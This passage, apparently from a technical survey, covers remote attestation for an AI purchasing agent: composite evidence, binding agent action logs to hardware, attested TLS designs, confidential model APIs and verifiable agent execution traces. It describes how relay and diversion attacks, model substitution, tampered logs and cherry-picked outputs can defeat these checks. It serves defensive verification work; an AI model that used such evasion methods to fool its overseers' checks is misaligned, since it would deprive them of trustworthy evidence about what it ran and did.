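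In the hierarchical pattern, a lead verifier receives all the evidence, splits it up and sends each piece to a component verifier. Each component verifier returns a signed partial result, and the lead verifier combines these results and may apply rules of its own. For the model server, the lead verifier could send the TDX evidence to Intel and the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. The lead verifier and the component verifiers must trust each other fully. A compromised lead verifier can approve a bad machine regardless of what the component verifiers found.

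The cascaded pattern has no permanent lead verifier. The first verifier judges the part it understands, then forwards all the evidence and its partial result to a second verifier, which does the same. The last one assembles the combined result and sends it back along the chain. The relying party may contact any of the verifiers, so it has to trust all of them. A single compromised verifier can drop evidence or insert a false result. Deshpande and colleagues recommend that each verifier sign its own result so that later verifiers and the relying party can detect changes, though this does not help if a verifier signs a wrong result.

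The patterns also differ in how much each verifier sees. Splitting the evidence can protect privacy because no component verifier sees the whole machine. In the cascaded pattern, every verifier can read the whole bundle unless the attester encrypts each part for the verifier that needs it. The draft by Deshpande and colleagues does not specify formats or how a verifier finds the next one. Its current version, from May 2026, will expire on 6 November unless they renew it.

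### The purchasing agent as a composite device

The manufacturer could try the same method with the orchestrator as lead attester. The finance director's verifier sends the orchestrator a nonce, and the orchestrator passes it to the model server and the contract store, which return their evidence. The orchestrator labels and hashes each piece, then places a hash of the whole list and the nonce in the 64-byte field of its own attestation report. The verifier then checks every signature, nonce and hash. This needs no new hardware, and the agent could be class 1 in Richardson and colleagues' classification. If the contract store supplies a verdict instead of raw evidence, the agent becomes class 5.

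If everything passes, the finance director knows that the three attested parts were running approved code shortly after the verifier sent the nonce. This is more than she could learn from the orchestrator's own report, but much less than the same procedure establishes about a machine with a GPU, because the machine provides five things that the agent lacks.

| What composition relies on | The model server | The purchasing agent |
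|---|---|---|
| A lead attester that can see the other parts | The virtual machine has a direct, encrypted session with the GPU | The orchestrator sees only replies from network addresses |
| One owner | The hosting company controls the whole machine | A different organisation operates each of the six parts |
| A fixed list of parts | The GPUs stay the same after deployment | The supplier's sub-agent can change with every order |
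| Shared reference values | Each vendor vouches for its own firmware, which many customers use | Each service has its own software, and two services have no measurements at all |
| An endorsement that the parts belong together | The platform's maker or operator can list its components | Nobody can write the complete list before the agent picks a supplier |

Being unable to see the other parts matters most for the discounts. The hosting company could forward the nonce to an attested model server and send the manufacturer's prompts to a cheaper, unattested one. The evidence would be genuine and fresh but would describe a machine that never saw the prompts. Sun and colleagues exclude the same kind of relay from their guarantee, but theirs runs over a server's internal wiring rather than the internet. An attested channel, which ties the connection itself to a measured enclave, plays the same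 role here as the session with the GPU.

Ownership affects who can prevent changes after the check. A hosting company can refuse to add a GPU while the machine is running, and Kostal and colleagues rely on that. The manufacturer cannot stop the document-hosting firm from replacing its software ten minutes after supplying evidence. It could ask for fresh evidence before every document, but only if the firm agrees to provide it.

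The manufacturer can partly solve the problem of listing the parts. It knows that every purchase uses the contract store and the open-weight model, so it can write a composition endorsement for those two and reject any bundle that omits either. It cannot do this for the supplier's sub-agent. It could approve a list of suppliers in advance, but each supplier would have to run an enclave and publish a reference value, and the manufacturer would have to update the list whenever a supplier released new software.

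The document-hosting firm may decline to publish its measurements as reference values. The multiple-verifier patterns permit this, because the firm's own verifier could examine the store's evidence and return only a verdict. The finance director would then have a signed statement from the firm that its own software is in order. This adds little to her existing contract with the firm unless an independent party runs the verifier or inspects the software.

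The all-or-nothing rule works badly here. If the finance director requires evidence from all six parts, every purchase fails, because the closed model and the price-search tool produce none. If she drops those two from the list, the combined result can pass even though the closed model may have received the discounts. A more accurate result would list all six parts and mark the closed model and the price-search tool as unattested. She would also need to know which data reached which part. The device formats do not record this, because the relying party does not need it for data that moves inside a closed machine.

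### Binding the agent's own record to hardware evidence

Composition can also join two kinds of information about one machine. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) starts from the action evidence package, a signed, append-only record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what resulted. The agent's own software writes this record, so it can be complete and correctly signed even if an operator has secretly swapped the model or disabled a safety filter. In Sokolov's phrase, "the witness is also the suspect". He compares the record to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes, and hardware evidence to a sealed flight recorder.

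His proposal binds the record of an action to hardware evidence about the machine. When the agent completes an action, the machine produces evidence that incorporates a hash of the recorded outcome and a fresh nonce from whoever will check it. A later reviewer can then use the record to judge whether the action was authorised, and the hardware evidence to judge whether the machine was in the state the operator claims. The verdicts for the record are Authorised, Unauthorised and Indeterminate. The verdicts for the hardware evidence are Attested, Contested (the measurements do not match the reference values) and Expired (the evidence or its supporting material is out of date). An order might be both Authorised and Contested, meaning that the record shows it was authorised but the machine was not running what the operator claims.

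Sokolov built a small test on one workstation using a software emulator of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that accumulates measurements in registers and signs them on request. Four registers held simulated start-up measurements, one of which was a stand-in for the model's hash. A simple program acted as the verifier. It checked the signature and the nonce and compared the registers with a recorded good state.

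| Test | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Expected state, fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different value in the model's register | Contested |
| Old evidence presented against a new nonce | Expired |
| A forged outcome presented with genuine evidence | Rejected |

The test shows that the binding can be built from existing tools and that the three hardware verdicts come out as intended, but not that the binding would withstand a dishonest operator. An emulated TPM is a program on the operator's own computer, and an administrator of that computer can get at its signing key. Sokolov states that the run supports no claim about real hardware. He also notes that the action record was synthetic, the verifier did not check any manufacturer's endorsement, and the test never hashed an actual model. All the records were authorised by design, so the run exercised only three of the nine possible pairs of verdicts.

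The core mechanism is less in doubt than the test might suggest, because it is old. Sokolov notes that Intel's SGX provides a field for binding application data to evidence, and Jin and colleagues' guardrail system similarly binds an input and a response to evidence on Amazon's enclaves. Sokolov attaches a record of authorisation and defines the combined verdicts. The binding shows that a particular outcome belongs with a particular machine state, but it does not remove the randomness of language models, so a reviewer who reruns the model may get a different answer.

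For the purchasing agent, the method would let the finance director check that the attested orchestrator produced the record of the bearings order and that nobody altered the bound outcome afterwards. Somebody other than the orchestrator's operator would have to issue the nonce at the time of the order, because an auditor who arrives in December cannot supply one for October. The model measurement, the most distinctive part of Sokolov's design, would not work for the closed model, because his register is in the machine that runs the agent.

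## Tying a remote call to an attested endpoint

The hosting company can forward a nonce to a genuine model server and send the prompts somewhere else, because neither of the orchestrator's two checks shows that the connection ends inside the enclave. The attestation check shows only that an enclave with the approved measurement answered recently, and the ordinary web certificate check shows only that the connection leads to the hosting company.

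*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the attack that exploits this gap an endpoint-substitution relay. The attacker redirects the orchestrator to their own machine, reads each prompt, passes it to the genuine model server over a separate connection and returns the genuine answer. The orchestrator receives correct answers and valid evidence, so nobody at the manufacturer has reason to suspect that the attacker has read the discounts. To prevent this, the signed evidence has to contain a value that ties it to the specific connection the orchestrator is using.

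### Ordinary TLS 1.3

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A full handshake in version 1.3 goes roughly as follows.

1. The client picks a secret number x and sends X = gˣ, its key share, together with a random number, in a message called ClientHello. The calculation takes place in a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work back from X to x.
2. The server picks its own secret y and replies with Y = gʸ and another random number, in a message called ServerHello. Each side can now compute gˣʸ and derive encryption keys from it. An eavesdropper sees X and Y but cannot compute gˣʸ.
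3. The server sends its certificate, in which a certification authority confirms that a public key belongs to a domain name. With the matching private key, it signs the transcript, which consists of all the handshake messages so far.
4. Each side sends a Finished message, a checksum of the transcript that depends on the new keys. Application data can then flow.

The secrets x and y are ephemeral, so they are used for only one connection, while the certificate's key is used for many. Someone who steals the certificate's key can impersonate the server on new connections but cannot decrypt an honest session, which would require x or y. The handshake contains no information about the server's software, so designers have added evidence about it in the certificate, inside the handshake and after it.

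### Evidence in the certificate

RA-TLS, which Intel developed for its SGX enclaves, uses the certificate. The enclave generates the TLS key pair itself and asks the hardware for evidence with this value in the field reserved for applications:

Hash(server's public key)

The server puts attestation evidence, which includes a hash of its public key, into an extension field of a self-signed certificate. During the handshake, the client checks the evidence and confirms that the hash matches the public key in the certificate. The server's signature on the transcript shows that it holds the matching private key.

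The client learns that the server holds a key that a measured enclave generated. If the key has ever left the enclave, the connection may end somewhere else. Sardar (2026) also points out in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* that an enclave without a trustworthy clock could have produced the evidence at any time in the past, so it shows nothing about the server's state when the connection opens. Yaroslav Rosomakho, whom Sardar quotes, replies that a short validity period and a reliable source of time may be enough in some deployments. He adds that the method needs no change to TLS and allows caching.

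A self-signed certificate also doesn't identify who runs the enclave. A certification authority can name the operator by certifying the same key, but that key then both identifies the operator and ties the connection to the enclave's evidence. An attacker who copies the key can start a new connection with a y they chose, sign the transcript with the key, and present the enclave's genuine evidence, which still matches the certificate.

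### Evidence inside the handshake

Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, propose a design known as early attestation. In their August 2026 draft, the client lists in its ClientHello the kinds of evidence it can accept. The server chooses one and sends the evidence in an extension of its Certificate message. The evidence has to contain a value called the binder, which comes from two steps, slightly simplified here:

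base = KDF(0, "attestation base", Hash(ClientHello…ServerHello))

binder = KDF(base, "attestation", Hash(server's public key))

KDF is the function that TLS uses to derive one value from others, and 0 stands for a string of zeros. The client computes the binder itself and aborts the handshake if the evidence contains a different one. Both sides' random numbers and key shares enter the first hash, so neither side alone can make two connections produce the same binder. Evidence with the right binder is therefore fresh and belongs to one connection and one certificate key.

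How much this proves depends on where the TLS software runs. Sheffer and colleagues also allow a split arrangement, in which the private key stays in the enclave and the rest of TLS runs outside. A compromised host could then perform the handshake itself and use the enclave to sign evidence. The draft relies on the enclave to check each binder against the key it holds, but even then, software outside the enclave has the session keys and can read the traffic. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol alone guarantees only that the enclave holds the certificate's key. To protect the discounts, the manufacturer would have to accept only measurements that include the TLS software.

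Evidence also takes time to produce. Sardar reports preliminary measurements by Markus Rudy on Edgeless Systems' Contrast. Opening a connection and delivering SEV-SNP evidence took a median of 140 milliseconds, and doing the same for TDX took 1,020. Verifying the TDX evidence added 340, mostly because of requests to remote services. The TCP connection that precedes a TLS handshake took about half a millisecond on the same machine. Rudy concludes that saving a network round trip, a common argument for attesting inside the handshake, matters little by comparison. Rosomakho objects that this depends on how far apart the parties are.

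### Evidence after the handshake

The client can instead complete an ordinary handshake and request evidence before sending anything confidential. TLS lets both ends of a finished session derive an extra shared value, called exported keying material (EKM), that outsiders cannot compute. *Application Layer Attestation* (2025), an IETF draft, builds on exported authenticators, which let a party prove over an open connection that it holds a further certificate. When the client requests evidence, the server returns a certificate that carries it in an extension, along with a signature and a Finished message whose key comes from the EKM. Because the EKM differs for every connection, an authenticator copied from another connection fails verification.

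This method leaves TLS unchanged and lets the client ask for new evidence without reconnecting. Sardar lists Google, Microsoft and the SCONE platform among its users. The method's main weakness is that an application could start using the connection before the evidence arrives. Paul Wouters raised this in November 2025, according to the minutes of the IETF's SEAT working group, and said he had not seen a formal analysis that covered it. Sardar's draft forbids sending confidential data before the check succeeds, and Rosomakho suggests adding a small layer between TLS and the application to enforce this rule.

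Formal analysis by another participant, Jonathan Hoyland, showed that exported authenticators do not bind to each other. If a server attests itself twice over one connection, the client therefore cannot conclude from the protocol that the same device answered both times. Sardar expects TPM measurements to link the two attestations.

| Where the evidence goes | What it is bound to | What it shows if the enclave's code behaves as expected |
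|---|---|---|
| Certificate (RA-TLS) | The server's public key | An enclave generated the key, possibly long ago |
| Inside the handshake (early attestation) | Both hello messages and the server's public key | An enclave that holds the key attested itself for this connection |
| After the handshake (exported authenticators) | The EKM of the finished session | The attester shares this session's secrets |

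### Relay and diversion

In a relay attack, an attacker passes genuine evidence from one endpoint to a client connected to another. In a diversion attack, the client connects to the wrong machine, which may have valid evidence of its own. For example, an attacker could rent or own a genuine TDX machine, start the approved model server on it, and redirect the orchestrator there. If the approved image reads its log destination from an unmeasured file, the attacker can collect the prompts. Binding the evidence to the connection does not prevent this, because the connection ends in the attested enclave.

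Gu and colleagues analyse such attacks by what the attacker must obtain. They identify two combinations that are enough:

- the service's certificate key, and access to a running enclave that the client's policy accepts
- the service's certificate key, and a copy of the secret that the evidence endorses

The second combination explains the weakness of certificate binding. If one key both names the service and receives the endorsement, a thief who steals that key needs nothing else. If the evidence instead endorses the ephemeral key share, stealing the certificate's key does not reveal y, so the thief still cannot read the traffic. The server also uses a new y for each connection, whereas a stolen certificate key may remain useful for months.

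The first combination remains possible whatever the evidence is bound to, but it becomes harder if the client accepts only particular machines. In *Attested Secure Channel Establishment*, Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for a way to link evidence to information about the attester's location, to prevent diversion. Gu and colleagues note that Apple's Private Cloud Compute requires the provider's authorisation as well as genuine hardware, although this moves some trust to the provider.

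Researchers have also looked for attacks with ProVerif, a tool that automatically explores a mathematical model of a protocol. Sardar's talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, *Design Space and Challenges in Design of Attested TLS Protocols* (2025), summarised the results. Evidence produced before or during the handshake is potentially open to relay and diversion attacks, and evidence produced before it is also potentially open to replay. He judged evidence produced after the handshake the safest of the three, though it adds slightly more latency.

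The results for the first two deserve more weight than the comparison with the third. At the November 2025 meeting, Sardar had shown results only for those two and said the work on the third was in progress. He was still analysing the post-handshake design in March 2026, though he thanked another participant, Nathanael Ritz, for verifying it independently. Sardar is also comparing a design he works on with its rivals.

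Much of the dispute concerns what the attacker has already stolen. At the March meeting, Ionuț Mihalcea, who works on early attestation, asked why the analysis considered the leak of one private key and not another. Sardar answered that the attack exists in that case and that other leaks were possible too. Sheffer and colleagues argue that binding evidence to the two hello messages resists relay just as well as binding it to the EKM does, since both values are unique to the connection. By Gu and colleagues' test, Sheffer's argument should hold when the enclave computes the binder from its own handshake. It is weaker when outside software supplies the binder, because an attacker who has stolen the certificate key might get the enclave to sign a binder for a handshake it never performed.

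### The SEAT working group

The IETF has set up a working group to choose a standard method. Its charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, limits the group to TLS 1.3 and its datagram version. The method may use TLS extensions and exported values, but it may not add, remove or modify handshake messages or change the key schedule, the steps by which TLS derives its keys. It must let either side or both attest, including a client that does not otherwise identify itself. The group must describe its use cases before writing the standard, while working with researchers on formal analysis.

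The use-case draft by Mihalcea and colleagues describes six use cases and nine desired properties. Every solution needs seven of these properties, the first of which is a cryptographic binding between the evidence and the connection. One use case covers services, such as AI agents, that keep a connection open and then take a high-impact action, such as making a payment. Before the action, the agent's peer should receive fresh evidence of the agent's current capabilities, policy settings and permissions, preferably without a new handshake. For the purchasing agent, that would mean checking the orchestrator again just before it places an order, using evidence that covers more than its launch measurement.

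Sardar objected to early attestation almost immediately. In *Early Attestation is Broken* (January 2026), he pointed out that the draft added a handshake message and changed the key schedule, both of which the charter forbids. He recommended taking it to the IETF's TLS group, where such changes are in scope and there is a process for formal analysis. Sheffer and colleagues replaced the new message with an extension and separated the binder from the key schedule. According to the minutes of the March IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, Sardar still considered the draft outside the charter, arguing that a constant input to the key schedule is still one of its secrets.

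Sheffer asked the group to adopt the draft at that meeting. In a poll, 7 participants said they had read the latest revision and 19 said they had not. The chairs wanted to adopt the use cases first and then compare the solutions against them.

By 15 September 2026 the use-case draft had become a working group document. The group's IETF page still listed early attestation (revised 20 September) and the post-handshake design (revised 19 September) as individual proposals. That month Sardar and others (2026) published a further draft against attestation inside the handshake, which also covers early attestation. Anyone building an attested channel today therefore has to choose a method without a standard to follow.

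### Binding evidence to the server's key share

TLSLatch, a system by Gu and colleagues, binds evidence to the server's ephemeral key share without changing the application, the TLS software or the certificate. A small program inside the confidential virtual machine monitors the machine's network traffic, and another program controls what the client can send.

1. The client's ClientHello goes out as usual, and the server replies with its key share Y.
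2. The program on the server confirms that Y came from an active connection on that machine. It refuses to attest a Y that somebody else supplies.
3. It requests evidence containing b = Hash(server tag, group, Y), where the tag marks the server's role and the group identifies the mathematical group that the two sides agreed on.
4. The client's program holds back the Finished message and any application data. It computes b from the ServerHello that it received and compares this with the value in the evidence.
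5. If the evidence passes, the program releases the data and stops intervening. If it fails, the data never leave the client.

The ordinary certificate check still runs independently, so an attacker who has only the certificate's key gains nothing. Gu and colleagues prove that such an attacker can recover a random ℓ-bit request with probability at most 2⁻ˡ plus a negligible amount. Their proof assumes that nobody can forge evidence and that the enclave's kernel, TLS software and observing program keep y inside the machine. Watching the traffic alone cannot establish the second assumption, so the verifier must approve those components through the measurement.

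The test server was a confidential virtual machine on Hygon CSV, a Chinese processor technology similar to SEV-SNP. The clients ran Linux, Windows and macOS.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Time for a 1 KB request | 6.09 to 13.04 ms, which is 2.89 to 5.84 ms more than plain TLS |
| Time for a 64 MB transfer | 0.4% to 4.6% more than plain TLS |
| Producing one piece of evidence | 3.37 ms |
| Requests per second with many clients | 271 at 64 simultaneous requests |
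| The same, checking connections in batches | 2,894, or 94% of plain TLS |

The extra time stays nearly constant because the gate operates only while the connection opens. But the hardware produces one report at a time, which limits a server to fewer than 300 new connections a second. The batch mode avoids this limit by attesting many connections together every five seconds. However, the client then sends data before the check finishes, and the oldest connection in a batch waited more than four seconds on average for confirmation, which is too late to protect a discount.

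TLSLatch covers only full handshakes, so users must disable session resumption, in which TLS reuses earlier keys to reconnect, and early data, which a client sends before the server replies. Each check remains valid for the whole connection, even if TLS updates its keys. The low overhead may not carry over to other hardware. Rudy's median time for TDX was about a second, compared with a few milliseconds for Hygon, though the two measurements cover different steps.

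### When the client has to attest

When the orchestrator requests a supply agreement, it is the TLS client, and the contract store must check the orchestrator's evidence before releasing the document. Early attestation lets the server request evidence in the client's Certificate message. In TLSLatch's mutual mode, the client first sends evidence bound to its own key share X. The server checks this and includes the client's binding in its own evidence over Y. Separate tags for the two roles prevent anyone from passing off one side's evidence as the other's. In a test between two confidential virtual machines, a small request took 8.88 ms with mutual attestation, compared with 6.10 ms when only the server attested.

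If the client is an SGX enclave, its evidence does not cover the ordinary software that calls it from outside, so a tampered program can call a genuine enclave with altered inputs or in the wrong order. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) extends RA-TLS to cover the calling program as well.

1. The enclave opens a TLS connection and takes the server's random number as a nonce.
2. It passes the nonce, through the calling program, to a trusted background program on the same machine.
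3. The background program hashes the caller's code and has the machine's TPM sign its start-up measurements together with Hash(nonce ‖ code hash).
4. A second enclave, attached to the background program, encrypts the nonce with a key that only enclaves from the same signer on the same machine can derive. The first enclave derives the key too and checks the result, so evidence relayed from another machine fails.
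5. The first enclave puts this evidence and its own into its certificate, and the server checks both against reference values.

Sasaki and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, another automatic prover, and found no replay, forgery or relay attack within the model. The model replaces the TLS handshake with a secure channel and leaves out the enclave's own attestation, so the result covers mainly the new steps. PRA-TLS treats the Linux kernel as trusted, although SGX protects an enclave's memory even from a hostile kernel. The median PRA-TLS handshake took 1,301 ms, including about 171 ms to create a new RSA key, compared with 2.758 ms for plain TLS. The purchasing agent does not need PRA-TLS, because its orchestrator runs in a SEV-SNP virtual machine and the manufacturer can include the whole program in the measured image. If the manufacturer moved only the part that handles credentials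 into an SGX enclave, it would face the problem that PRA-TLS addresses.

### The call to the model server

Suppose the orchestrator is about to send the supply agreements to the open-weight model, and the TLS connection ends inside the hosting company's TDX machine. The orchestrator and the model server exchange key shares. The server puts a value derived from the handshake into its TDX evidence and can use the same value as the nonce for its GPU evidence. The orchestrator passes both pieces of evidence to its verifier, along with the value it computed itself. The verifier checks each piece of evidence and confirms that the GPU belongs to the TDX machine. The orchestrator sends the prompt only after these checks pass.

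The finance director can conclude that only the measured machine and its GPU could read that prompt, and that the reply came from them. If the measured code checks the hash of the weights it loads, she can also conclude that the declared open-weight model produced the reply. These conclusions fail if someone breaks the enclave. The closed model's API and the price-search tool provide no attestation to tie a call to, so their answers need a different kind of proof.

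The agent may call the model dozens of times during one purchase, and it can send all the calls over one connection without needing new evidence each time. But the evidence describes the machine as it was when the connection opened. By Rudy's figures, reconnecting once per purchase would add about 1.4 seconds, a short delay for a task that involves negotiating with a supplier.

A hosting company with many customers would probably use a load balancer to spread requests among its model servers. Load balancers often end the TLS connection themselves so that they can read each request and decide where to send it. The orchestrator's connection then ends on an ordinary machine, which decrypts the discounts and opens a second connection to a model server. Any check that binds the evidence to the client's own connection fails, because the model server's evidence refers to a different handshake. The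 hosting company could make a certificate check pass by copying the enclave's TLS key to the load balancer, but only if the approved code allowed the key to leave the enclave.

The simplest solution is passthrough, in which the load balancer forwards the encrypted bytes without reading them and TLS ends in the model server. TLSLatch works in this arrangement. With passthrough, the load balancer can't choose a server based on the content of the request. Finding an approved server in a large fleet is a separate problem.

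The other solution, used by Alibaba Cloud's confidential inference service, keeps the load balancer's TLS connection and adds a second layer of encryption inside it. The client encrypts each request under keys that it establishes with an attested server key, so the gateway handles only ciphertext and routing information. In tests by Gu and colleagues, TLSLatch finished 64 MB transfers 44% to 82% sooner than Alibaba's method, but Alibaba's method was faster for 1 KB requests because it reused a key that it had already established. Most prompts from the manufacturer's agent would be far smaller than 64 MB, so the extra layer would add little delay.

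The hosting company could also run the load balancer in a separate enclave and offer evidence for it. The orchestrator would then have an attested channel to the load balancer, but would have to rely on the load balancer's measured code to check the model servers behind it. The SEAT group's page lists a July 2026 draft on bridging attestation with proxies, but that too is an individual proposal.

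## Calls to model APIs and tools that offer no attestation

When the orchestrator calls the closed model's API or the price-search tool, it can still prove the narrow claim that it sent certain bytes to a certain company's server and received certain bytes in return. Two methods produce such a proof without the service's help. An agent needs them less often as more services attest themselves.

### Which services offered evidence by late 2026

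OpenAI's general offer to API customers, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), was a promise not to keep eligible customers' prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Automated checks look for misuse across related requests and report only its type and severity to OpenAI. These measures limit what OpenAI's staff can read, but they give customers no evidence to verify.

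In November OpenAI began testing a service that might offer attestation. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI can process prompts from a small group of business customers in what it calls "attested confidential environments". The service was in alpha, with no date for general release. OpenAI had not disclosed the technical design, according to *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. It was therefore unclear whether customers could check which model had answered, or only that the machine was confidential.

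Anthropic has described a design in which only two of its servers handle unencrypted user data. The API server turns a prompt into tokens, the units of text that a model reads, and the inference server runs the model. Anthropic's systems release decryption keys only to attested software, but a customer would learn from that attestation only if Anthropic passed on the evidence. *OpenPcc*, a June 2026 paper on open software for confidential model serving, notes that Anthropic's published work came without a deployable implementation. Anthropic's newer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards concern storage. They keep customers' data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026).

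Google Cloud rents out confidential GPU machines with hardware-signed attestation. That attestation covers software the customer installs, so it would suit an open-weight model but not a closed one. *OpenPcc* (2026) judges the guarantees of Google's own Private AI Compute hard to verify.

Several smaller companies did offer evidence with their model APIs, mainly for open-weight models. They include NEAR AI, Tinfoil, Phala (through its RedPill service), Venice and 0G Labs, whose *0G Private Computer* (2026) advertises that every request runs in a TEE. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry, fetches and checks evidence from four of them every day. In its May 2026 results, only one of 22 entries passed every required automated check, although some failures were just outages or renamed models. The registry's manual audits gave NEAR AI and Tinfoil its "Stage 1" grade, but NEAR AI's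 grade applied only to customers using a particularly strict client program.

Phala's models on RedPill started from a development version of the operating system, with a script that let the operator log in as administrator. The script was part of the measured configuration, so the hardware signed valid evidence for a machine with a back door. NEAR AI's gateway had no list of approved hashes and accepted any TDX machine with current patches. On 5 May a client requested DeepSeek-V3.1 and the service silently substituted a Qwen model. The client caught the swap because it compares the name of the model served with the name it requested.

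Evidence from the model server also doesn't cover the rest of the service. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar (2026) notes that Venice must check customers' API keys, count their usage and route their requests, and says attestation should cover this whole path. In the approach described in Phala's *Confidential AI Models*, the customer verifies an attested gateway, which records whether it verified the model server behind it.

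Hosted tools and agents offered less evidence. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a protected workspace, secure sign-ins and a separate check before each action among the safeguards for dots, its always-on agents. OpenAI operates these controls itself, and none of them gives outsiders evidence they can verify.

### Why an ordinary TLS session proves nothing to a third party

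In TLS, the server signs only the handshake, and the client and server protect the data that follows with keys they share. The client knows that a reply came from the server because only the two of them have the keys and the client didn't write the reply itself, but nobody else can rule out that the client wrote it. If the manufacturer gave an auditor the session keys and a recorded answer from the closed model, the auditor could not tell whether the answer was genuine or the manufacturer had written and encrypted it afterwards.

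Someone other than the client therefore has to take part in the session. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to do this, in which either a trusted program carries the messages or a second party holds part of the session keys.

### The TEE proxy

A TEE proxy is a small program in an enclave that sits between a client and a remote service. Town Crier, a 2016 system for supplying outside data to blockchain programs, is an early example. A call through a proxy could go as follows.

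1. The orchestrator checks the proxy's evidence and opens an attested channel to it.
2. It sends the request, including the API key that identifies the manufacturer as a customer.
3. The proxy opens an ordinary TLS connection to the service, checks the service's certificate, and forwards the request.
4. When the reply arrives, the proxy signs a record of the domain name, the request and the reply, using a key that its evidence covers.
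5. The orchestrator receives the reply and the signed record. Anyone with the record can check the signature and the proxy's measurement.

The proxy decrypts everything in step 3, so both the proxy and the service see the plaintext. The manufacturer has to trust the hardware maker and the proxy's code to keep its prompts secret as well as to keep the record accurate. Grigor and colleagues call secrecy more fragile than accuracy, because some attacks on enclaves read protected data through timing or cache behaviour without changing what the program does. They recommend proxies for data that is public or not very sensitive, such as price feeds.

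### The notarised transcript

The second method, which Grigor and colleagues call a Web Proof, keeps the plaintext from the intermediary. It relies on multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without revealing their secret inputs to each other. Grigor and colleagues use an existing implementation, TLSNotary.

1. The client and a second party, the notary, jointly perform the TLS handshake with the service. Each ends up with only a share of the session keys. To the service they look like one ordinary client.
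2. They encrypt the request together and process the reply together. The client learns the plaintext and the notary does not.
3. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript, a short value that fixes its contents without revealing them.
4. The client shows a verifier whichever parts of the transcript it chooses. It can disclose the question and the answer and hide the API key.
5. The verifier checks those parts against the commitment, the notary's signature and the service's public key.

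The client cannot forge a reply, because it never holds the complete keys before the notary signs. The notary learns neither the contents nor which server the client contacted. But a notary that colludes with the client, or loses its signing key, makes forgery possible. So if the manufacturer ran the notary itself, the proof would not persuade a suspicious supplier. Grigor and colleagues suggest an independent public notary, several notaries that share the role, or a notary inside an enclave.

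| | TEE proxy | Web Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the whole exchange in plaintext | The client, the service and the proxy's enclave | The client and the service |
| Who must be trusted for the record | The hardware maker, the proxy's code and the service | The notary and the service |
| What an attacker gains by defeating the proxy or the notary | Forged records and readable prompts | Forged records |
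| What changes for the service | Requests arrive from the proxy's address | Nothing |

### VET's model of an agent

An agent may make dozens of calls, so a proof of a single call does not show what the agent did as a whole. Grigor and colleagues at the University of Oxford built a framework called VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) to combine such proofs. In the case it addresses, unlike the manufacturer's, the orchestrator runs on an ordinary machine whose operator, the host, may be dishonest. The host might replace the model, alter its inputs or invent an answer. Grigor and colleagues cite allegations that developers of supposedly autonomous agents wrote their agents' messages themselves for financial gain.

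VET defines an agent as a language model, called the core, and a set of tools it may use. The core takes the transcript so far and returns text and a set of tool calls. Each tool takes text and returns text. An execution trace is the full sequence of outputs, tool calls and results from the agent's loop. An output is authentic if a valid trace of that agent contains it, either as text from the core or as an input to a tool.

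Verifiers need to know which agent they are checking, so the Agent Identity Document (AID) lists the agent's core and every tool, with instructions for verifying each. For a model behind an API, the entry gives the model's name, the server's address, the notary's public key, and hashes of two small programs. One turns the transcript into a web request, and the other extracts the output from the response. The agent's identifier is the hash of the whole document, so changing the model's name or adding a tool creates a new identifier.

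Each component needs a proof system for its own relation between inputs and outputs. For a tool t, the relation is

R(t) = {(x, r) : r = t(x)}

and for the core it is the set of transcripts paired with the outputs that the core gives for them. The host collects a proof for each step. A verifier checks every proof, confirms that the steps fit together (a price in one prompt must match the price that the tool returned earlier) and looks for the claimed output in the trace.

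### The composition theorem

Every proof system resists some attackers and fails against others. A Web Proof is sound against a dishonest host, but not against one who has the notary's signing key. If Adv stands for the class of attackers that a proof resists, the theorem states that the combined scheme is complete, meaning that honest runs always pass, and sound against

Adv(agent) = Adv(Core) ∩ Adv(t₁) ∩ … ∩ Adv(tₙ)

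The symbol ∩ means that an attacker must belong to all the classes. For a proof by contradiction, suppose such an attacker persuades the verifier to accept an output that the agent never produced. The verifier has checked that the steps are consistent, so at least one step must pair an input with a false output and still carry an accepted proof. The attacker has then forged that component's proof. Because the component's proof system is sound, this happens only with negligible probability. If a trace contains N proofs and an attacker can forge each with probability at most ε, the chance that any proof is forged is at most Nε, which stays negligible for a trace of bounded length.

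The intersection can only shrink as an agent gains tools with new kinds of proof. Suppose the core has a Web Proof and a price tool has a TEE proxy on Intel TDX. An attacker who can extract keys from TDX but cannot corrupt the notary is outside the intersection. That attacker could forge a low price, feed it to the real model and receive a genuine Web Proof of the resulting bad decision.

The theorem also needs a proof that r = t(x), but a notarised transcript shows only that a certain server answered x with r. The theorem therefore assumes that each external component in the AID behaves according to its specified interface, which excludes faulty components and services that collude with the host. This assumption may matter little for a public price feed, but for a closed model it takes for granted what a suspicious customer would like to check.

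Grigor and colleagues acknowledge several further limits. The host can withhold or delay outputs, and it can replay an old proof because the scheme does not guarantee that proofs are fresh. The core's output is random, so a host could put the same question to the model twenty times and submit the answer it liked best with a valid proof. The formal model has one core that calls tools in sequence. The manufacturer could list its second model and the supplier's sub-agent as tools, but the trace would then show only their inputs and outputs.

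### What the proofs cost

Grigor and colleagues measured both methods from a Google Cloud machine with four virtual processors. Each test message had a 500-byte request and a 1-kilobyte response. Because each call resends the earlier rounds of a conversation, the table gives Web Proof times for rounds 1 and 32.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, round 1 | Web Proof, round 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
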